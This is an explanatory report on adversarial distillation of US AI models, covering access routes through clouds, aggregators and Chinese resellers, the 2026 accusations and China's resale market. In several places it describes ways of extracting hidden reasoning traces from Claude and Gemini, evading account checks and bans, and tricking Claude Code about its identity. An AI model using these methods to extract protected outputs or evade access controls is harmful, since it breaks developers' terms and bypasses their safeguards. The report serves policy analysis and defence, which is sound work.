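# Cloud providers, resellers and the policing of access to AI models

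## How a model reaches its users, and how its answers can train a rival

Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train large AI models and sell access to them. A person types into a chat window, or a program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and a server runs the model and returns an answer. The customer does not normally receive a copy of the model. The developer may operate the server itself, but customers often go through another company, which may be a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, a routing service that offers many developers' models under one account, or a reseller that the developer never approved.

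Developers set conditions on access to their models. Anthropic, for example, does not sell its Claude models in China and forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. Since 2025, US developers and government agencies have accused rival laboratories, mostly Chinese ones, of using intermediaries to evade such conditions and collect answers in bulk to train their own models. Whether an intermediary can detect this and has to act on it depends on how requests are routed and on a mix of law, contract and customary practice.

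### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A team sends the teacher a large set of questions, stores the answers and throws out the poor ones. It then trains the student to produce answers like the remaining ones.

In a small academic case described in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated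 use out of one expensive query.

The team never needs the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which developers guard closely. Access to the teacher's internals does help, though. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The teacher's owner can train a student on those probabilities or on the model's internal activations. An outsider usually has only the finished text. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what the outsider's student can learn depends partly on how many outputs the outsider obtains and how much computing power it has for training.

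### Four uses of a stronger model's answers

Copying answers is the simplest form of adversarial distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the practice into four uses. It argues for sanctions and tighter export controls. Its policy conclusions are contested, but its technical description is fairly conventional.

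Training has two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by having it imitate good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by giving it hard problems and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). A stronger model's output can be useful in both phases.

The first use is generating synthetic training data. Good text on the internet is finite, so developers ask a capable model to invent scenarios, tasks and solutions, and train on those. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the results, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a 2026 paper that Reuters also found, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o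 to write plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents. Those plans helped train a smaller model to do the organising.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as a sequence of intermediate steps followed by a final answer. A student model that trains on the whole trace gets the working as well as the result. Many US developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning, and people who want it try to obtain it in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, in which users submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask the stronger model to criticise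 and improve it.

Developers can also use a stronger model to clean their training data, though this use attracts less attention. The model can pick out duplicates, junk and solutions with subtle mistakes. It only has to mark each item to keep or drop, so none of its own text needs to enter the training set.

The last use is grading. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem and a grader decides whether the attempt deserves a reward. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 is easy. CNAS contrasts this with converting an entire codebase into another programming language while preserving every feature, where only a highly capable model can judge the result. Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts sent grading requests of this type, in which the prompts supplied a scoring guide and had Claude mark answers against it. Some users also ask the grader to explain its mark in full, which gives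 them a reasoning trace as well.

All of these requests can be innocent. A teacher may want to see the working, and a software company may want a second opinion on its code. The Frontier Model Forum, which has a similar list of methods, concedes that each can serve benign purposes and that this makes detection a significant technical challenge.

It is harder to say how much a rival gains. According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. CNAS cites limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved a model's scores on specific benchmarks. Measuring the gain directly would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. Remler and Hayum point out that outside analysts have neither the models nor the data, and that the training runs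 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why permission matters

Developers routinely distil their own large models to offer smaller, cheaper versions. Black Forest Labs did this with its premium image generator. OpenAI has sold business customers tools for distilling its models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3.

The clearest comparison with the disputed cases is Apple's deal with Google. The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple has complete access to Google's Gemini model in its own data centres and may use it to produce smaller models. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) explains that Apple asks Gemini to perform a series of tasks, collects the answers and the reasoning, and trains a smaller model on both that can run on a phone. *Large-Model AI for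 Apple Devices* quotes an Apple vice president who later described the company's 2026 models as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* says that Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret.

So legitimate and illegitimate distillation can use the same technique, and the difference is whether the developer has agreed to it. Google agreed to Apple's use and could set a price and terms for it. Adversarial distillation is done at scale through access that the developer has not authorised, although definitions differ on whether the actor must also be foreign.

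Developers also argue on safety grounds that a student model may learn a teacher's skill at writing code or answering biology questions without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both make this argument, which is plausible, but neither publication includes a test of how much of the safety training carries over. The argument also applies to licensed student models, since they need safety work too.

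Distillation is not in itself illegal, as Reuters notes, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique when US officials raised the matter in July 2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* observes that the US developers now complaining themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data.

### The companies along the route

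The developer has the strongest reason to police access, because its business depends on having a better model than its competitors. The fees from a campaign to copy its model are small compared with the harm of helping a rival.

Cloud platforms such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft run developers' models on their own infrastructure and sell them alongside storage and computing. They have an interest in good relations with the developers, but they profit from offering many models rather than from any one model's lead. CNAS notes that the three companies' platforms also carry models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which are among the companies that Anthropic accuses.

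Aggregators such as OpenRouter and Eden AI pass requests on to other companies that run the models. An application developer who uses an aggregator writes the connection once, can switch to whichever model is cheapest or best for a task, and has a fallback when a provider goes down. Aggregators earn their money by processing as many requests as possible.

Self-hosted gateway software does the same job on the user's own machines. A firm might install LiteLLM, an open-source program, to manage all its model accounts and spending in one place. Its requests then reach the model's host without passing through another company that could keep records identifying the user behind them. In practice, no one can withdraw the software either, because a user who loses one copy can start another from the same public code.

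Transfer stations are unauthorised resellers that relay requests to models their customers are barred from using. Many of them build on two open-source projects, One API and New API, which is a modified copy of One API. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that New API has 25,400 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) and 1.25 million downloads of its packaged version. Because New API is general-purpose software, these measures of its popularity do not show how many transfer stations exist.

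The user at the end of the route may be a student who needs a translation or an AI laboratory that needs data for a training run. Routes can also be combined. For example, a transfer station may hold accounts with a developer and two clouds, and send each request through whichever account still works.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a relay works. The customer sends a request with a key that the relay issued. The relay checks the key, attaches the credential for one of its own accounts with a provider, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage for billing. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the provider, so the relay can read the whole exchange. The customer cannot tell from outside whether the answer is the provider's own or a substitute.

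### Four signals, and who sees them

CNAS sorts the evidence of misuse into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals are the content of requests and answers. Identity signals include the account, its age, its email address and its payment method. Network signals concern the origin of the traffic, such as the IP address and whether it matches the country on the account. Behavioural signals appear over time, such as a high volume of requests, the same template recurring across many accounts, or a switch to a new model on the day it is released.

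Suppose a company wants Claude to mark computer programs. Each request contains a program, a scoring guide and an instruction to give a mark out of ten with reasons. The company plans to send 40,000 requests in a month. It could be running an online course or training a model.

If the company opens an account with Anthropic, Anthropic receives the text, the account and payment details, the internet address and the pattern of requests over the whole month. If it buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon receives the requests and holds all of that information. Anthropic may see little or none of it, partly because Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. If the company uses an aggregator, the aggregator can send the 40,000 requests from its own account and servers instead of the customer's, and can split them among several hosts. Each host can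 read the prompts it receives, but they look like any other traffic from that aggregator.

| Signal | Direct to the developer | Through a cloud platform | Through an aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Developer | Cloud; developer sees little or nothing | Aggregator, and the host that runs the model |
| Identity | Developer | Cloud; developer sees little or nothing | Aggregator; the host may see only the aggregator's account |
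| Network | Developer | Cloud; developer sees little or nothing | Aggregator; the host may see only the aggregator's servers |
| Behaviour | Developer, on its own service | Cloud, on its own service | Aggregator; each host sees a fragment, mixed with other customers' traffic |

The table combines the CNAS analysis with Xie and colleagues' account of relays. It describes what each company could see, though the company may not look at it. CNAS warns that a cloud provider's privacy commitments may limit how its staff use the data, and that the security, trust-and-safety and sales teams may each have only part of the information.

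With self-hosted software, the model's host still sees the user's real account and address unless the user takes further steps to hide them. A transfer station hides them for the customer by supplying purchased credentials, routing traffic through changing servers in several countries, and mixing a laboratory's requests with those of ordinary customers. It cannot hide the prompt, which has to reach the model in readable form.

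The prompt is weak evidence by itself, however. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had seen in bulk, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. The company grew suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Showing that accounts are coordinated requires comparing their identity, network and behaviour.

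### Where a duty to act comes from

An intermediary that can see misuse is not necessarily obliged to act on it. An obligation may come from statute or regulation, from a contract, or only from the intermediary's own policy, and people who argue about what clouds and aggregators "should" do often do not say which they mean.

US statute compels little action, as CNAS read it in June 2026. An aggregator that could identify the customer behind a suspicious request does not have to share that information. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers routine exchanges of warning signs across the industry. Under export law, the Commerce Department can place a foreign company on its Entity List, which bars exports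 of controlled items to that company without a licence, but the department does not currently treat answers from a model's API as a controlled item. Criminal law applies more directly to the resellers, since using fraudulent credentials to gain access may amount to wire fraud or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Most of the prohibitions are in contracts. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to resell the service or use it to train competing models. ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' terms, reproduces a similar clause from Anthropic's commercial terms, with an exception for uses "expressly approved by Anthropic". OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, subject to exceptions. A contract binds only the parties to it, which is a weakness where resellers are involved, because the laboratory that ends up with the answers may never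 have accepted the developer's terms.

Much of the rest is voluntary. Anthropic says that it has built systems to detect distillation, tightened verification for educational and start-up accounts, and shared technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on the large-scale distillation of US models by Chinese companies. In non-binding recommendations, the agencies urged US AI companies to watch for anomalous "prompts, accounts, networks, and behaviors", to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers, and to share information with cloud providers and aggregators.

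The same measure can have any of these bases. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity before or during service. Banks run these checks because the law requires them. Lawfare lists live biometric checks of this kind among the barriers facing people in mainland China who try to use American models, along with geographic blocking, phone verification and credit card requirements. A developer that adopts such a check voluntarily can also relax it, and its decision does not bind a cloud platform or aggregator that sells the same model unless a contract or law extends it to them.

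## The distillation campaigns against US models disclosed in 2026

Anthropic and Google both described distillation campaigns against their models in February 2026. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in June, and in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Most of the public evidence comes from the developers or the US government. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind it, but they can check whether the numbers and dates are consistent.

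### The February disclosures

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for only about 150,000, roughly 1% of the total.

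Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata (the information sent with a request besides its text), signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used their metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the laboratory. The metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the requests against the company's public product roadmap.

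A shared payment method or a match with a named employee is much better evidence than a suspicious prompt. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so readers have to trust its analysis. Linking an account to a laboratory's researcher also does not prove that the laboratory trained a model on the answers, since AI researchers also use chatbots and coding tools for everyday work. The evidence of training is fullest for MiniMax. Anthropic found that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch quickly, so the campaign's match with MiniMax's product roadmap is probably stronger evidence.

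According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from transfer stations, which it calls commercial proxy services. These services spread requests over large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own API and on third-party cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

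Anthropic did not say whether the 16 million exchanges include cloud traffic or, if so, how much. If the total covers only Anthropic's own service, the campaigns may have been larger than reported. The count could also be too high, because requests from laboratories were mixed with those from resellers' other customers, and Anthropic did not explain how it separated them.

Google had published a smaller case eleven days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. One instruction required Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's main language. The breadth of the questions suggested to Google that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised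 the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

Google did not say who was behind these prompts. It attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and noted that they can use legitimate API access. Its evidence therefore does not point to China in particular, and suggests that some distillers do not need a reseller or a false identity.

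### Alibaba and the arithmetic of accounts

On 10 June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic. The company counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters saw the letter and reported these figures in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), but the story does not give Anthropic's grounds for blaming operators affiliated with Alibaba.

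According to Lawfare, Anthropic also told the senators in the letter that distillation campaigns turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" and would help Chinese companies match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips. In February it had argued that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so did not show that the controls were failing. The company benefits if lawmakers accept this argument, so its figures need outside checks, though they may be right.

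Anthropic's next figures, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much higher. The report, published on 10 September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic now accused seven Chinese laboratories, according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals should not be added together.

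The September publication also contained an allegation about privacy. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of misusing their own users' data by passing it to Claude during distillation.

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives an idea of how each campaign would have looked to someone watching one account at a time.

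| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 in total, over an unstated period |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million in 45 days | 25,000 | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the peak day | 3,500 | About 850 that day |

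A programmer with an AI coding tool can easily send 26 requests in a morning. A daily limit low enough to stop the campaign described in the June letter would therefore have cut off many ordinary customers. A developer can detect such a campaign only by comparing accounts, and a company that hosts only some of them has fewer to compare.

Averages can mislead, though. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which works out at more than 3,400 each. If about 3,500 accounts sent all the peak traffic in the September figures, each sent about 850 requests a day. Limits on single accounts would have had more effect in these cases, but a legitimate business running automated agents could also send 850 requests a day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise notes that large corporate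 workloads can produce some of the same warning signs as distillation.

### The September advisory

The US government's most detailed public accusation came on 8 September, in the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They went further than Anthropic had in February by calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

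The agencies listed four routes: the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and transfer stations. They said the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, a campaign could switch automatically to another. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the operators also used software to remove identifying metadata from requests and to check whether a provider had begun to send worse answers.

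The agencies suggested detecting distillers by looking for consumer subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business and new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. CyberInsider adds accounts that run around the clock or connect from several internet addresses. Most of these signs identify heavy use of a single account, so they would be better at detecting the shared subscriptions than the 26 requests a day in Anthropic's letter. The agencies also called for developers, clouds and aggregators to share intelligence, which would help more against thinly spread campaigns because companies could compare accounts across platforms.

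The agencies advise providers to alter responses, which means making answers less useful without telling the recipient. CyberInsider gives two examples for cases where the provider is highly confident that a customer is distilling: reducing the depth of the reasoning and sending requests to a weaker model. A provider that misidentified an honest customer would be quietly selling them a worse product. The quality checks that the agencies describe would also help a well-organised distiller notice the change and move elsewhere.

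Some of the conduct described in the advisory is not distillation. The agencies said MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and review MiniMax's own software, and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. This use could break Anthropic's regional restrictions even if none of the output was used for training.

### Checking the advisory's dates

The agencies listed twelve US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve US models came out after that:

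- Claude 3.7 in February 2025
- the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in spring 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025
- Grok 4 in July 2025
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025

These eight models cannot have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The last three also fall outside the agencies' stated period. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025 under the same names, and several of the listed models could have contributed to those updates. But the agencies described R1 as "released in early 2025".

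The dates also weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3. Only OpenAI's older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were available early enough to affect it. DeepSeek may well have distilled those, but the list is not evidence that Claude, Gemini or Grok helped produce the models that made DeepSeek famous.

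A similar problem affects the claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The two models launched 37 days apart, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that training on a teacher's answers comes near the start of a long post-training process, and that a laboratory then has to generate and filter more data and carry out extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers in those weeks and might have used some late in training, but the agencies did not explain how they reached their conclusion.

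Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so nobody needs a false account to obtain its answers. The list therefore seems to cover all the US models whose outputs Moonshot used, whether or not it evaded restrictions to get them.

Some evidence comes from outside the US companies and agencies. *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes a study by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues that ranked models by how likely they were to have been distilled from other models. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 came at or near the top. Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. This suggests that their training data contained other models' outputs, but those outputs could have come from chatbot conversations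 that people posted on the public internet. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that some of these cases may not have been adversarial.

### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the day after the advisory appeared. A spokesperson said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson again defended distillation as a standard technique that American developers also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry said China would respond with "resolute countermeasures" if the United States took action against Chinese AI companies on this pretext.

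Alibaba did not immediately respond when Freifeld of Reuters asked about the June letter. It also had not responded to the Global Times by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at an institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

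The charge of a double standard has some basis. In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quotes Elon Musk's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied, "Partly." Lambert believes that most American start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have done something similar with Claude, GPT or Gemini. He knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a developer restricted a company's accounts for distillation.

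However, the ministry's defence of distillation does not answer the whole accusation. The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate and object instead to fake accounts, disguised locations and attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Lambert also considers these practices wrong and would call them "jailbreaking or abuse". He fears that the term "distillation attack" will discredit a method that academics and small companies depend on.

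### How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Even if every accusation is correct, the number of exchanges does not show how much the resulting models improved. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written on the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, Lambert estimated the amount of training data by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that basis, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, with MiniMax collecting most of them. The same assumption gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba. Nobody has published the actual average length of an exchange, and these totals would change in proportion to it.

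Lambert thought 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, his team used about 20 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and guessed that a small team had run them without much of the company knowing.

The quantity of answers is also a crude measure of how much a student model gains from them. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Lambert later wrote that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the teams behind the leading open training datasets had struggled to make use of stronger models.

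Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks for the effect of distillation in published results. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on only about 4 billion tokens. Reaching the same scores without distillation would have required several times as much computing power in pre-training for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and over a hundred times as much for MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

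The savings vary so much between the two tests that Epoch AI does not treat them as a measure of general ability. Smaller students also lost more of the teacher's skill. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. From broader examples, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, so distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

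Reinforcement learning is the main reason to think that distillation's contribution is shrinking. In this phase of training, a model learns mostly from its own attempts at a problem, which another model's answers cannot replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. A rival can ask Claude to grade them, as Anthropic said DeepSeek did, but Lambert argues that this is messy, expensive and unlikely to improve the model much. He expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as advanced physics. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on beren.io, similarly accepts that a stronger model's answers are an efficient way to start training a reasoning model, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress.

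CNAS gives distillation more weight, arguing that well-funded companies in a very competitive market would not put such effort into it without some benefit. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has relatively few companies that sell expert-written data and training environments, which may leave its laboratories dependent on American models. Toner (2026) likewise told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that finding or creating effective training data is a major part of advanced AI development.

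These arguments make it likely that the laboratories benefit, but give little indication of how much, since a company may take an easy shortcut for a modest gain. Lambert's explanation is that Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, and that getting into a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Under those conditions, distillation is a way to rent computing power, and it can be worth a lot of effort without being essential.

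The performance gap between the two countries' models is also inconclusive. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Distillation could be keeping the gap that small, but so could good research. CNAS notes that Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or chosen to concentrate on the skills that customers pay for.

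The disagreement matters most for predicting what would happen if US companies closed every route. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have extensive data of their own. It expects Chinese suppliers to meet the remaining demand. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, has also suggested that blocking distillation could backfire. In Lambert's account of the argument, laboratories that rely on answers from American models may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead, and losing access would force them to learn.

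## China's market in resold model access

If US developers closed every route into China, most of the people who lost access would probably not work at AI laboratories. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the resale market in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The buyers she describes include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, as well as businesses that build the models into their own products. Her profiles come from informal conversations, so they indicate the range of customers but not how much each group buys.

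### Why people use a reseller

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supports users in mainland China. Anthropic checks phone numbers and credit cards, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company more than 50% owned by firms based in an unsupported region. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

The developers set these barriers themselves, and US export controls do not currently cover a model's answers. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), a survey of 100 resellers by a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, nonetheless describes the barriers as US export controls.

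A customer who pays a transfer station in yuan, through WeChat or Alipay, avoids all of Anthropic's checks. Many customers use these stations because they want help with programming. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that US models held the top six places in a coding index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in June 2026. The highest-ranked Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max.

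Sources disagree about whether large companies buy from transfer stations. CNAS reports that CloseAI, one of the biggest stations, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, says that leading companies seldom use them, for fear of exposing code and business plans. CloseAI's claim is advertising, and large companies have other ways to get access. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that ByteDance and Ant Group accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

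### Software, servers and shops

Few people run every part of the business. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or means of payment. Transfer stations buy from these suppliers and sell access wholesale to smaller resellers, who sell it to individuals. If Anthropic shuts out one station, the station's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

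Free software keeps the cost of entry low. An operator estimated in China News Weekly's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or a few hundred dollars, is enough to open a station. The article also mentions a factory worker who set one up by following a tutorial and eventually took in thousands of yuan a day. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information, for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to US models.

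CNAS used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for servers running One API and New API. Compared with similar open-source tools, the two programs were unusually common in Hong Kong and Singapore, which CNAS takes as a sign that both cities are major hubs.

The security company Team Cymru found a more dispersed market. *80,000 relay servers help users in China ...* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11% of them. Nearly all ran either sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. CNAS looked for other programs, so neither scan covers the whole market. The servers are not all separate businesses, since one operator may run many and some Chinese developers have built private relays to avoid the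 commercial ones.

Team Cymru also measured traffic from seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API. The relays uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers could not read the prompts and did not conclude that this was distillation. The ratio would fit ordinary programming, because a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) sends large amounts of existing code and conversation with each request and often gets a short reply. Grading or cleaning training data could produce the same pattern. A campaign to collect long worked answers should download more relative to what it uploads.

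### Prices and the cost of a ban

Customers typically pay one yuan, about 14 cents, for tokens that would cost a dollar from the developer. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%. Operators express the price as a multiplier of the official rate, so a station with a multiplier of 0.1 charges a tenth of that rate. China News Weekly quotes an advertisement offering 0.07 and an operator who had seen competitors at 0.03.

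Part of the discount comes from the developers' own pricing. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly subscription that allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API, and an operator can divide it among many customers. One operator told China News Weekly that he had served dozens of people a day from a single account. Operators also collect free trial credits, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit educational discounts. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that some operators route requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots, so those companies pay for the tokens. Stolen credit cards supply some accounts, though nobody has established how many. The operator who spoke to China News Weekly believed that a price below a tenth of the official rate usually meant an illicit source.

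CloseAI includes a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS. An operator can profit from an account even if it is eventually banned. Suppose a station buys a $200 subscription and resells access at 14 cents on the dollar. It recovers the $200 once customers have used tokens officially priced at about $1,400, and it loses money on the account only if the ban comes before then. How quickly Anthropic detects an account therefore matters more to the operator than how many accounts Anthropic eventually closes.

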